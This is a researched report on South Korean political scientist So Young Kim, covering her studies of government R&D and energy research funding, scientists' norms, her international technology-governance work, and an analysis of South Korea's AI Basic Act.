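# So Young Kim on AI policy and governance in South Korea

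## Who is So Young Kim, and what has her research found?

So Young Kim (김소영) is a South Korean political scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a science and engineering university in Daejeon. She studies science policy, including how governments pay for research, how countries train scientists and engineers, and how public bodies deal with emerging technologies. She has also served on many government committees and advised international organisations. Her KAIST affiliation distinguishes her from other people in Korean public life who share her name.

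### Career and public offices

Kim earned a bachelor's degree (1993) and a master's (1996) at Seoul National University, then went to Northwestern University in the United States as a Fulbright scholar. She earned a second master's there in 1999 and a doctorate in 2004, according to *So Young KIM*, her member page at the Korean Academy of Science and Technology. At Northwestern she studied international political economy and mathematical methods in the social sciences, according to *So Young Kim*, a profile by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation. She taught political science at Florida Atlantic University from August 2004 to December 2006 and has worked at KAIST since February 2007.

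Her online biographies give her different titles, mostly because they come from different years. KAIST's *So Young Kim* calls her a former head of the university's Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy and the current Vice President of its International Office. GESDA's text still lists her as director of the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which KAIST opened with the World Economic Forum in December 2019, and mentions her recent election as co-head of a citizens' science coalition. rndcircle's *김소영 교수*, a page in an online directory of Korean laboratories, dates the coalition post to January 2020, so GESDA's text probably dates from about then. The latest dated record is Park Hee-beom's *[인사] KAIST* (2026), a staff notice of 27 July 2026 in the news outlet ZDNet Korea. It lists 김소영 as 국제협력처장, head of the international cooperation office. The notice ranks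 that post below the university's vice-presidents (부총장) and college deans, so "Vice President" makes it sound more senior than it is.

Ministries have sought Kim's help with energy and science policy, but none of the committees listed for her has AI in its name. She chaired the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's review of policy on spent nuclear fuel, where getting the consent of people who live near a storage site is even harder than the engineering. KAST dates that post from May 2019 to April 2021. For the Ministry of Science and ICT, GESDA lists her on committees on the national science and technology vision, the evaluation of research programmes and the five-year plan for the science and engineering workforce. She also chaired a special science and technology committee of the Presidential Commission on National Integration.

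KAIST lists "emerging technology governance" among her fields. The term covers the laws, standards, institutions and informal rules that steer a technology while its uses and effects are still uncertain. The usual difficulty is timing, because early rules rest on guesses about what the technology will do, but waiting gives companies and users time to build habits around it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, the general AI law in force since 22 January 2026, is one attempt at such governance. Much of Kim's statistical work, though, concerns an earlier stage, when governments decide whether to fund the research at all.

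### How governments fund research

Before Kim turned to research budgets, she worked in political economy and studied how governments respond to economic shocks. Her laboratory's page in the rndcircle directory, *김소영 교수 연구실*, lists her 2007 article in *International Organization* on trade openness and economic volatility. It dealt with the "compensation hypothesis", the idea that countries exposed to world markets build bigger governments to protect their citizens from shocks. She later published articles on whether "Asian values" exist (2010) and on public opinion about climate change (2011 and 2014).

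In *Government R&D funding in economic downturns*, Kim (2014) asks whether a country's type of capitalism affects what happens to government research funding in a recession. Economic uncertainty shortens the time horizons of people and governments, which makes research easy to put off because it takes a long time to produce benefits. But people and industries in trouble also want the state to spend more, and it is not obvious in advance whether laboratories will get any of that extra money or lose out to unemployment benefits and company rescues.

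The theory she tested, "varieties of capitalism", comes from the political scientist Peter Hall and the economist David Soskice. It sorts rich countries by how their firms do things they can't do alone, such as raising money, training workers and settling wages. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, firms do these things mainly through competition and contracts. Investors focus on short-term profit, employers hire and fire easily, and workers protect themselves by learning general skills they can use in other jobs. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, firms rely on lasting relationships with banks, unions and industry associations.

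The theory's central claim is that the institutions within each type of economy support each other, which Hall and Soskice call institutional complementarity. A bank that lends for the long term lets a firm keep its staff through a bad year. Staff who expect to stay will learn skills that only this firm can use, and those skills let the firm improve its products in small steps over decades. Without long-term lending, the other arrangements are worth less. Applied to science, the theory gives a government in a coordinated economy more reason to maintain research funding in a slump, because so much else in the economy depends on long-term commitments.

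Kim tested this on 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using up to 651 country-years of data from 1981 to 2011. Because the data followed the same countries over time, Kim could see how spending moved as each economy rose and fell, and whether that movement differed between groups of countries. She found that government research funding was distinctly counter-cyclical in the coordinated economies, meaning that these governments supported research more when growth was weak. She called the evidence "largely supportive" of the theory.

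This claim compares groups of countries, and such comparisons can't easily show what causes a difference. Countries rarely change their type of capitalism, so researchers can rarely observe how a change affects the research budget. Coordinated economies also differ from liberal ones in other ways that could produce the same pattern, such as the share of the research budget that goes to defence.

*Public Investment in R&D in Reaction to Economic Crises* (2018), a later discussion paper on the same question from the German economic institute ZEW, found that public research spending in 26 OECD countries from 1995 to 2015 was strongly pro-cyclical, meaning that on average it fell when the economy did. But countries varied a good deal, and Kim studied a different period, so her result could still hold for one group of countries. Among rich countries, her article is evidence only that the coordinated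 economies protect science in a recession.

*Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises* (2021) describes Kim's article as an exception in a thin literature, and Pellens and colleagues (2024), in *Research Policy*, also count it among a handful of earlier studies. Their analysis covers 25 years and groups countries by innovation performance, whereas Kim grouped them by type of economy.

Her next large comparison was about energy, a field in which politicians had been promising new technology for decades. In *Energy R&D towards Sustainability*, Inkyoung Sun and So Young Kim (2017) asked why governments spend such different amounts on energy research. Fossil fuels still supplied 81% of the world's primary energy at the time, down from 87% in 1973. Sun conceived, designed and carried out the data analysis, and Kim refined it and wrote the main parts of the paper.

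Averaged over 1974 to 2012, countries' annual energy research budgets ranged from $1.7 million in Iceland to $3.9 billion in Japan. Population accounts for some of that gap, but Japan also spent 18.12% of its government research budget on energy, compared with 0.34% in Poland. The United States had the largest total budget for energy research, development and demonstration (prototypes and field tests), at $4.7 billion, and gave renewables one of the smallest shares of any country.

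Sun and Kim grouped the possible causes under three headings. Supply-side causes are a country's resources for doing research, such as its scientists, patents and total research spending. Demand-side causes make new energy technology more or less attractive: dependence on imported energy, carbon dioxide emissions, electricity use and the size of the oil-refining industry. Institutional causes are political, such as whether the governing party is on the left or the right and how strong the opposition is. Sun and Kim then ran regressions on data from 34 OECD countries to estimate how much a budget changes with each factor when the others are held constant.

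| Factor | Government energy research budget | Government renewables research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total national research spending | About $18,000 more for each extra $1 million | More in absolute terms |
| Share of national research done in higher education | Much weaker effect than for renewables | $1.8 million to $3.2 million more per percentage point |
| Oil refinery output | $8.8 million more per extra megaton | Less, in money and as a share |
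| Governing party one step further left | $38 million less | No significant effect |

Total research spending includes energy research, so the two should rise together almost by definition, as Sun and Kim acknowledge. A sensible explanation for the university result is that renewable technologies were younger than oil and gas technologies and relied more on basic research, which universities do more of than companies.

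The paper focuses on its result about oil. Countries with large refining industries spend more public money on energy research overall but less on renewables. Sun and Kim suggest that the oil industry may influence government budgets, and that public money may then replace research that oil companies would otherwise have funded. They advise policymakers to study the industry's role in research funding before dismissing it as an obstacle, and they want governments with large oil sectors to promote renewables more strongly to offset the industry's negative effect.

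The strength of this finding depends on the regression model. A fixed-effects model uses only changes within each country over time. A random-effects model also uses differences between countries, and assumes that any country characteristics it omits are unrelated to the factors it includes. The Hausman test, the usual way to choose between them, was inconclusive, so the paper reports both. In the main regressions for energy research in general, refinery output is statistically significant in the random-effects model but not in the fixed-effects one. The $8.8 million figure therefore describes what sort of country spends more on energy research, and is poor evidence that a country will raise its research budget after building another refinery.

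Country size also complicates these results, because large economies have both higher refinery output in megatons and larger research budgets. The number of research staff in a country rises and falls closely with refinery output, emissions and electricity use, which makes it hard for any regression to separate their effects. The random-effects model explains 78% of the variation in how much money governments give to energy research but only 34% of the variation in energy's share of the research budget, which suggests that much of the good fit comes from big countries having big budgets. However, refinery output is also associated with a higher energy share, which would not grow just because a country is large.

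The finding about political parties is unexpected, since parties of the left are usually thought friendlier to public spending on clean energy. It is also the weakest finding. Party had no significant effect on energy's share of the budget or on renewables. Most factors also stopped being significant once the model accounted for the tendency of budgets to resemble the previous year's. The two exceptions named in the paper are total research spending and refinery output. The negative link between refining and renewables also held after the same adjustment.

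Sun and Kim acknowledge other limitations. Nearly all the countries they study are affluent, because poorer ones lacked the data. They group solar, wind, biofuels and other renewables into one category, although governments may treat them quite differently. They also use oil to represent all fossil fuels and leave coal and natural gas to future research.

In both budget studies, government spending follows the structure of the existing economy. Coordinated economies kept up their long-term commitments in bad years, and countries with large oil industries spent on energy research but neglected research on sources that might replace oil. Governments' declared goals explain rather little of this spending. Almost no political variable had a significant effect in the renewables regressions, where one would most expect politics to matter, which surprised the two researchers.

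### What scientists believe about their own work

Kim's research on scientists also concerns money. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that modern science has an unwritten code, which an observer can infer from scientists' behaviour and widely shared attitudes. *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*, an explainer from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), sets out his four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria fixed beforehand, whoever makes it. Communality, or communalism, means that findings belong to the whole scientific community and that scientists should share them. Disinterestedness means putting knowledge ahead of personal gain. Organised scepticism means testing every claim before accepting it.

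Critics have long complained that this picture is idealized and that it suits scientists, because a profession that polices itself so well can tell politicians to stay out. In *The Ethos of Science and Its Correlates*, So Young Kim and Yoonhoo Kim (2018) noted that there was little research on whether working scientists hold these norms. They used a survey of 633 Korean scientists to find out who endorses the norms and what correlates with endorsement.

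They chose Korea because most of its researchers had trained in the United States, the country where Merton described their profession, and because the Hwang Woo-suk case had forced many of them to think about research ethics. Hwang was a cloning researcher at Seoul National University whose celebrated stem-cell results turned out to be fabricated. The study related each scientist's support for the norms to demographic factors and to socialisation into science, meaning how a person absorbs the profession's expectations.

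Communalism stood out among the norms. Support for it depended strongly on the size of a scientist's research funding, their professional network and their involvement in affairs outside the university. Kim and Kim connect this with the growing commercialisation of academic research. For example, a scientist with a patent pending or company funding has a reason to withhold results that a scientist on a small public grant may not have.

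A survey of this kind records what people say they believe, and a researcher who agrees that data should be shared may still not share it. The association alone also can't show which way the influence runs, since large grants may change what scientists think about sharing, or scientists with certain views may be better at winning large grants. The Hwang affair gave Korean scientists a reason to have considered opinions on research norms, but it may also have taught them which answers sound respectable, so the figures may not apply to countries without such a scandal.

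The result still poses a problem for science policy, because governments usually decide the size of a grant separately from the rules on sharing results. If funding and outside work are associated with different views on who owns a discovery, a ministry that expands grants may be working against its own sharing rules.

Kim's later publications also examine how funding relates to the conduct of research. rndcircle lists *To boost basic science, look to values, not just budgets*, which she wrote alone for *Nature* in June 2022. In May 2023 she and Seolmin Yang published a study of biomedical and life-science research with US federal funding. According to its title, work that integrates different kinds of knowledge is more disruptive, in the sense of turning a field in a new direction, when its funding sources are similar.

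She has also written for readers outside the university. In 2021, the year before South Korea's March 2022 presidential election, KAIST published 『대통령을 위한 열 가지 과학 질문』 (*Ten Science Questions for the President*). KAIST credits it to Kim Sungeun, Kang Miryang, Sung Doohyun, Lee Seulgi and So Young Kim, in that order. Her co-authors' research ranges from robots and disability to the regulation of medicines and the history of pesticides, so the book's position on any one question may not be hers.

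The same caution applies to her laboratory's publication list, which mixes her work with that of students and colleagues. The only title on generative AI in the list is a 2024 article on gender and future policy in the magazine *Behind Sciences*, and rndcircle lists E. C. Khor as its author.

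## What is her record on the AI Basic Act and AI regulation in Korea?

Searches for Kim's name with the Korean terms for the AI Basic Act, AI regulation and AI ethics found no statement by her on Korean AI law, so this report attributes no position to her. The searches did not cover parliamentary hearings. Her biographies do include related items. GESDA lists her as chair of a network on the Fourth Industrial Revolution at the Korea Federation of Science and Technology Associations, and KAIST mentions a 2024 award for national strategic technology from the Minister of Science and ICT. That ministry also runs the AI Basic Act, but the award doesn't show what she thinks of it.

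The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive national law on AI. Korean writers more often call it the second, after the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, says only that South Korea was the first country to combine national strategy, support for industry and regulation in a single AI law.

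### What the law requires

The Act places duties on businesses that develop and provide AI and on businesses that provide products or services incorporating it, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the American law firm Cooley. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim translates these as "developer" and "deployer", but the second term can mislead readers who know EU law, where a deployer is any organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Under the Korean Act, a deployer offers an AI product or service to others, while a company that buys one for its own use is normally a "user" and has hardly any duties.

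For these businesses, the rules depend on the type of AI. Cooley summarizes the definition of generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and features of its input data to produce text, images, sound or video. Article 31 requires providers to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, and to label what it produces. If the output could pass for a real recording or photograph, the provider must mark it clearly enough for people to notice. The rules are somewhat looser for artistic works such as films, so that labels don't spoil them.

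Article 32 covers AI systems trained with computing power above a threshold, which the enforcement decree (the government's detailed rules under the Act) sets at 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science minister.

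The Act imposes the most duties on high-impact AI. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, lists ten areas in which a system may qualify as high-impact: energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear energy, criminal investigation, employment, loan screening, transport, public services and education. The government can add areas by decree, but only those with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the enacted law.

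The Act has more articles on promotion than on regulation. In the amended Act's table of contents, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles, and the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten. Some of those ten impose no duty and instead offer support, such as for safety testing and certification.

The legislature amended the Act before it took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the government's draft decree, dates the vote to 30 December 2025. Changes to the national AI strategy committee and to support for specialists applied from 22 January 2026. The rest, including measures to get public bodies to use more AI, took effect on 21 July. The industry chapter of the amended law has new articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI services.

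One amendment to the Act classifies people who have difficulty using AI products and services as "AI-vulnerable groups" and guarantees them a part in policymaking. The draft decree of May 2026 extended the category to women returning from career breaks, job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, on the ground that they have less access to expensive, powerful services. Job seekers may well have more reason to worry about employers' use of AI, since software may decide whether anyone reads their applications even if they have no wish to use AI themselves.

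### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads applications, scores recorded interviews and recommends which applicants to reject. An employer buys it, and a graduate applies for a job there.

The program is high-impact if it meets two conditions, according to *Determining High-Impact Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the science ministry's guidelines by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. It must operate in one of the listed areas, and it must be likely to significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, or put them at risk. The program easily meets the first condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), which compares the Korean and European laws, shows that the list covers evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan screening".

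The second condition takes more judgement. A program that rejects people before any recruiter has seen their applications probably meets it, since it controls access to a livelihood, while one that only removes duplicate applications probably doesn't. Many products fall in between, because they produce a score and leave the decision to a recruiter. It would then matter how often recruiters depart from the score, because if they almost never do, the program is in effect making the decision.

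Article 33 makes the software company responsible for checking this before it sells the product, and the company can ask the science minister to confirm the answer. If the program is high-impact, Article 34 requires the company to:

- run a risk management plan;
- prepare to explain the program's results, its main criteria and, in outline, its training data, as far as is technically possible;
- have a plan for protecting users;
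- put people in charge of supervising the system;
- keep documents that show it has done all this.

A sensible risk plan for interview software would include checking whether the program marks down candidates with regional accents or speech impediments. Article 31 also requires the company to tell users in advance that the product relies on high-impact AI. Article 35 requires the company only to make an effort to assess the product's effect on basic rights.

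The penalties are mild and mostly indirect. If a company appoints nobody to supervise the program, the ministry can investigate under Article 40 and order the company to correct the problem or stop. Article 43 allows a fine, of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), only if the company ignores that order. Failure to give the advance notice, unlike a missing risk plan, can lead to a fine straight away. The ministry has also said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year, until late January 2027 at the earliest.

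The advance notice is due to the "user", which in this case is the employer. As a user, the employer has no duty under the Act to tell the graduate that a program scored the interview. The Act separately defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects. Under Article 3, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, where technically and reasonably possible. But that article is a statement of principles, and the provision on fines does not mention it.

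The law is less clear if the employer builds the program itself and uses it only on its own applicants. The Act's duties apply to businesses that provide AI, and it is debatable whether an employer "provides" anything to the applicants it screens.

### The argument over promotion and regulation

Before the National Assembly voted on the bill, Kang Do-hyun, then second vice minister of science and ICT, described it in an interview with MLex, a regulatory news service, as "basically a law for the promotion of innovative policies". He argued that a government needs an established law to carry out its policies, and he thought this one would help South Korea make use of its integrated ecosystem for developing AI. Kang repeatedly denied that the bill would regulate businesses strictly, but he did not say that support for industry came at the expense of managing risk.

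In July 2024 the nominee for science minister, Yoo Sang-im, also supported a soft approach to AI policy, as Choonsik Yoo reported in *South Korean science-minister nominee supports soft approach in AI policy* (2024). He defended the science ministry's leading role in AI policy, which makes the ministry responsible both for the growth of the AI industry and for deciding when to investigate it. The ministry knows the technology well, but it has an obvious reason to avoid using its powers.

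Companies had doubts even about this light version. In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), a report for a Korean free-market institute, the economist Jeon found that firms welcomed the greater legal certainty and the prospect of more state support, but worried that the high-impact category was vague enough to apply very widely. They have some reason to worry, since Cooley describes the Act's definition of AI as broad, covering any electronic implementation of abilities such as learning, reasoning and perception. Some of the statistical formulas that banks have long used to screen loans might now count as AI.

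In response to the complaint about vagueness, the government lets a firm in doubt ask the minister for a ruling and provides official guidance to read first. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Information Society Agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI, generative AI and domestic agents (the local representatives that large foreign providers must appoint) on 22 January 2026. The duties began the same day, so firms had no time to adapt to the published guidelines beforehand. The delay in fines partly makes up for this, but it helps less for a small company whose main cost is the paperwork, which is due whether or not anyone enforces it.

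ITIF objects to the computing threshold as well as the broad definitions, and warns that "blunt regulatory mandates" could undo the Act's strengths. Few Korean developers are likely to reach the threshold, which weakens the claim that it burdens them. The better criticism is that it misses risky models, because training compute is a crude measure of danger. Jeon's report notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a high-performing model at low cost, and a rule based on the size of the training run may miss a cheap model that is just as capable as an expensive one. The high-impact rules cover some of these models because they apply according to how a system is used, but a small model that is good at writing malicious software could escape both sets of rules.

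Civil society groups think the Act regulates too little. When the government published its draft decree in late 2025, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would damage competitiveness (Sangeun Lee, *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, Hankyung, 2025). These complaints conflict less than they seem to, because a start-up can find the documents expensive to produce even if they don't help the rejected applicant.

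The groups base their case on harms that have already happened. A report by APC and Jinbonet (2025), an international network of digital-rights groups and its Korean member, describes hate speech and privacy violations by the chatbot Lee Luda. It also cites AI recruitment systems and an immigration-control project at Incheon Airport that gave AI developers facial recognition data without the subjects' consent. In most of these cases the people harmed had not bought an AI product, so a law that mainly protects the buyer would have given them little protection.

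Korean activists were making this kind of argument long before AI became a political issue. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* traces the movement to a lawsuit over the military's surveillance of civilians, which an army private had exposed in 1990. The plaintiffs sought damages from the state for using their personal data, although nobody had entered their homes or hurt them. The Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their personal information in 1998. It is natural for groups with that history to ask what a person can demand from an organisation that holds a file on them, and the AI Basic Act contains little on this.

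Yang Seung-yeop (2025), writing for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a government research institute, points out that another statute, the Personal Information Protection Act, gives people rights of consent and information concerning AI in Article 37-2. The graduate could ask the employer to explain a rejection, and in some circumstances could refuse to accept an automated decision. But the article covers only fully automated decisions, so an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection, provided the recruiter's part is more than a formality. Yang judges that the AI Basic Act combines a European concern for basic rights with an American concern for industry, and somewhat favours industry.

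The government has since tried to address the wider worries through ethical guidance. The *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), which several ministries issued jointly on 21 August, acknowledge excessive dependence on AI, changes in employment, disinformation and the question of fair payment for the data and creative works used in training. They are meant for everyone who develops or uses AI, including the employer in the example, whom the Act's main duties don't cover. But the Act sets no fine for ignoring them, and they give a rejected applicant little recourse beyond complaining.

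Kim Myung-joo, who heads the government's AI Safety Institute, now shares some of the critics' concern. The institute has its own article in the Act. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), a ZDNet Korea interview of 19 November, he warned that AI can also harm people who don't use it. He argued that a state which has announced a transition to an AI society must give citizens somewhere to take the new problems it causes them. The graduate could already report the software company to the science ministry, but an investigation would be about the company's compliance, and any fine would go to the state.

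## What has she contributed to international technology governance?

Kim's traceable work on AI is mostly international, and most of it came out of the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR), which she used to direct at KAIST. Outside the centre, she has advised UN agencies and development banks and coordinated a Korean project to found a university in Kenya.

### How KPC4IR began

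The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, made the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" its theme in January 2016. The Forum uses the term for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. Two months later in Seoul, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, which may be why the term became more than a conference slogan in South Korea. In *Roles of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Inclusive Growth during the Pandemic*, Kim (2020) showed her audience a timeline that starts with these two events, with the second labeled the "AlphaGo Shock".

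She had already lectured on what the AlphaGo match meant. In the abstract, published in *Co-designing technology and policy for high-risk technologies* (2019) by IPUR, a risk-communication institute at the National University of Singapore, she dates a change in public discussion to AlphaGo. She writes that digital technology had been changing politics and the economy for two decades, but that the newest advances were casting doubt on human control over technology, which people had long taken for granted. The abstract is too short to show how serious she thought that loss of control might be.

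In July 2017, KAIST set up the Fourth Industrial Revolution Intelligence Center, a forerunner of KPC4IR. That October it held a roundtable with the Forum, which led to a letter of intent and an agreement on pilot projects in blockchain and precision medicine, according to KAIST. KAIST's notice lists Kim as the contact. President Moon Jae-in and the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, agreed to work together in April 2018, and KPC4IR opened on 10 December 2019 with the science ministry as the third partner. Kim belonged to one of the Forum's Global Future Councils, its groups of outside experts, from August 2016 to August 2018, according to KAST. Her membership overlapped with the negotiations, but that doesn't prove she took part in them. A staff notice by Jeong in the newspaper Asia Economy lists her as head of the centre from 1 March 2020.

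The centre researched technology trends, tried out policy frameworks and held seminars for lawmakers. KAIST's *Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR)* describes the centre's aim as a national policy that would "focus not just on regulation but also promotion". The AI Basic Act later took much the same approach, but the KAIST text is institutional publicity and Kim may not have written it. In June 2024 the World Economic Forum announced another Korean centre, in Gyeonggi Province, the region around Seoul. Its *Republic of Korea Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Launch* (2024) emphasises start-ups and regional growth.

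### A guide to AI in healthcare

KPC4IR's most substantial work on AI was a guide for patients, journalists, doctors and health officials, who have to rely on medical AI without being able to inspect it. The centre spent about a year on it with IPUR and Sense about Science, a British charity, and presented it at a data-mining conference on 15 August 2021. IPUR's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Healthcare Decisions* (2021) lists Kim first in the KAIST team, as director, followed by three researchers. It is a joint text, so one can't attribute particular passages to her.

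The three organisations thought that the debate about medical AI had focused on privacy and neglected reliability. Hardly anyone would trust a technology tested on only ten people just because their data had been kept safe. The guide therefore gives readers three questions to ask developers and hospitals: what data the system is based on, what it assumes about patients and disease, and how far decisions can rely on it.

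A German program for diagnosing skin cancer shows why the first question matters. It correctly identified nearly 87% of suspicious lesions, compared with 79% for 58 dermatologists who saw the same images. But its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of fair skin, so the result is poor evidence of how well the program works for patients with darker skin.

Asking the second question would have helped in Chicago. In 2017, a university hospital system there built a program to predict how long patients would stay, so that doctors could prioritise those likely to leave soon and free up beds. Postcode was one of the best predictors, because people from poor neighbourhoods stayed longer. Acting on it would have moved help towards richer patients, who were also more often white.

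The guide illustrates the third question with 100 recovering alcoholics, ten of whom will relapse. A program with 85% accuracy is wrong about 15 of them, and those 15 could include all ten who relapse. By extension, a program that always predicted "no relapse" would be 90% accurate but useless. A program can also perform worse in a clinic than in a test. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand was 90% accurate and took under ten minutes instead of up to ten weeks, but it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because their quality was too low.

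Kim explained the purpose in *Korean Researchers Present World's First AI Medical Research 'Guidelines'*, an August 2021 news report. She said that active public discussion about the robustness of medical AI would improve the technology and establish trustworthy standards. In a statement for KAIST, she said the team had focused on reliability so that data would be representative and of good quality.

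The guide relies on public pressure and probably works best for hospitals, which can refuse to buy a product if its maker won't answer the questions. Patients can ask the same questions but have much less power to insist on answers. The guide does not oblige companies to reply, so its effect depends on whether regulators or large buyers require answers.

### Advice to international bodies and a university in Kenya

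According to her KAIST profile, Kim has advised the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the World Health Organization, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and four UN bodies concerned with development, the environment, industry and the Asia-Pacific region. Her advice covered emerging technology governance and science-based development aid, which builds a poorer country's own capacity in science and technology. The profile gives no dates or results, so her work for any one organization could have ranged from a single workshop to years of advising.

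The Kenyan project is better documented. KAIST began about fifty years ago with a $6 million loan from the US aid agency and a plan by Frederick Terman, a former provost of Stanford University. South Korea wanted to do the same for Kenya by helping it found a graduate university in Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. Korea Eximbank, a state bank, would lend the Kenyan government $95 million. Kenya's education ministry appointed KAIST and two architecture and engineering firms to design the campus and the curriculum, according to Konza Technopolis (2019), the body in charge of the city.

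Kim worked on the feasibility study, which Korea Eximbank funded, according to GESDA, and became project coordinator in January 2019. She explained the plan two months later in Times Higher Education's *KAIST passes on founding favour by establishing Kenyan university* (2019). She hoped the institution would be "Kenya's university" and not a branch campus, and said the Korean government had chosen a loan over a grant to ensure Kenyan ownership. It would teach only graduates, because Kenyan universities already had large undergraduate programmes but the country lacked advanced training and research. She also acknowledged that the project would help KAIST become a "global leading university".

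The argument for a loan is somewhat persuasive, because a government that must repay the money has a reason to care whether the university succeeds. KAIST's own history also supports it. But Kenya must repay the loan even if the university does poorly. KAIST doesn't carry that risk, though it was to write the curricula for the six initial departments and help train the first staff.

The work ran years late. The plan in Asian Scientist's *KAIST And Kenya Partner On Education, R&D* was to finish the campus by 2021 and admit the first 200 students in 2022. In January 2022 a senior Kenyan official was still inspecting the excavation, according to *KAIST Construction* (2022) from Kenya's Ministry of Education. TechMoran's *Hopes for Konza City as Korea's KAIST Completes Construction of the Kenya-AIST* (2025) reported in April 2025 that construction was complete. The campus has laboratories, a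 library, housing and its own wastewater plant, according to AAK's *Kenya Advanced Institute of Science of Technology Project* (2026), but it is unclear whether teaching has begun. In 2019 Kim said she would judge the university's success by whether it took "a central role in science and engineering research as well as education", not by whether it opened. It will be years before anyone can tell.

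### The lecture of December 2020

Kim gave her fullest account of technology and development on 1 December 2020, at an international conference on using emerging technologies against COVID-19. In her slides, she called such technologies "perpetually" emerging and illustrated this with the Forum's top-ten lists for 2019 and 2020, which have no item in common. With new technologies constantly emerging, a government that writes a separate law for each one will always be behind.

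She argued that the pandemic was speeding up the Fourth Industrial Revolution much as the Second World War had opened an age of science and technology. One of her AI examples was BlueDot, a company whose platform combined more than 100 datasets, including air travel and disease reports, to follow outbreaks. Another was a research contest on contact tracing that the US standards institute NIST and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from April to August 2020. Phones can estimate how close two people are from the strength of a Bluetooth signal, but a body or a wall between the phones weakens it, so people sitting together may seem far apart. The organizers invited teams to correct for this with machine learning and data from the phones' other sensors.

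Better software could not solve the whole problem. According to the following year's healthcare guide, Singapore's tracing app reached only about 30% of the population in three months, short of the 50% to 70% it needed, because many people saw it as surveillance. Singapore reached 70% after the government handed out a separate device that did the same job.

Kim's main example of inclusive growth, meaning growth that benefits poorer people and countries, was Rwanda. By May 2019, drones from the company Zipline carried more than 60% of blood deliveries outside the capital. Rwanda had worked with the Forum from 2017 on performance-based regulation for drones, and its cabinet approved the framework in 2018. Under this approach, the regulator sets the required result and the operator chooses how to achieve it. For example, the regulator might set a maximum risk of injury to people on the ground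 rather than forbid any flight beyond the pilot's sight, as a conventional rule might. An operator could meet that limit with parachutes, better navigation or routes over empty land.

Kim presented the framework as a new standard for open, accountable access to airspace, and noted that new businesses had followed in crop surveys, pest spraying and infrastructure inspection. The blood deliveries are weaker evidence for the framework than they seem, because Zipline began flying in Rwanda in 2016, before the framework existed. The approach also needs officials who can check an operator's safety case, and a result they can measure. Drone crashes are easy to count, but the same method would be much harder to apply to software that screens job applicants, since a person it wrongly rejects may never find out.

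On her last substantive slide, she asks when technologies matter and answers "how it is used and by whom", as opposed to when and how someone invents it. This was two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and her AI examples each did one job, so a regulator could judge each system by that job. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list in advance. During training, its developer makes some of the choices that affect its safety, such as whether it will help a stranger write malicious software. Those choices are closer to the invention stage, which she ranked below use. The "by whom" part of her answer has lasted better, as governments now argue over who should have access to the most capable models.

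### The KAIST–NYU summit

On 6 and 7 February 2026, KAIST and New York University held a summit on AI governance in New York. KAIST (2026) names Kim among the researchers who presented Korean work on the subject but does not quote her. About 60 specialists attended, including staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and about 450 people came to the public discussion. Ryanna's *Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit* describes a room full of philosophers who could answer an engineer immediately.

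The organisers wanted recommendations people could act on. Three working groups had been preparing since December, covering what AI rules should require, what kind of body should oversee them and how to put them into practice. Participants then debated and voted. For the oversight body, they looked at American models, including the Food and Drug Administration, which examines evidence about a drug before a company may sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which also supervises aircraft in service.

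Two of Kim's KAIST colleagues have formal advisory roles on AI at the UN. Kim Ju-ho, a computer scientist whom readers could easily confuse with her because both are Professor Kim, sits on the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, The Korea Times (2026) reported. Moonjung Choi advises the AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Moonjung Choi of KAIST Appointed as Sole Korean Advisory Board Member*.

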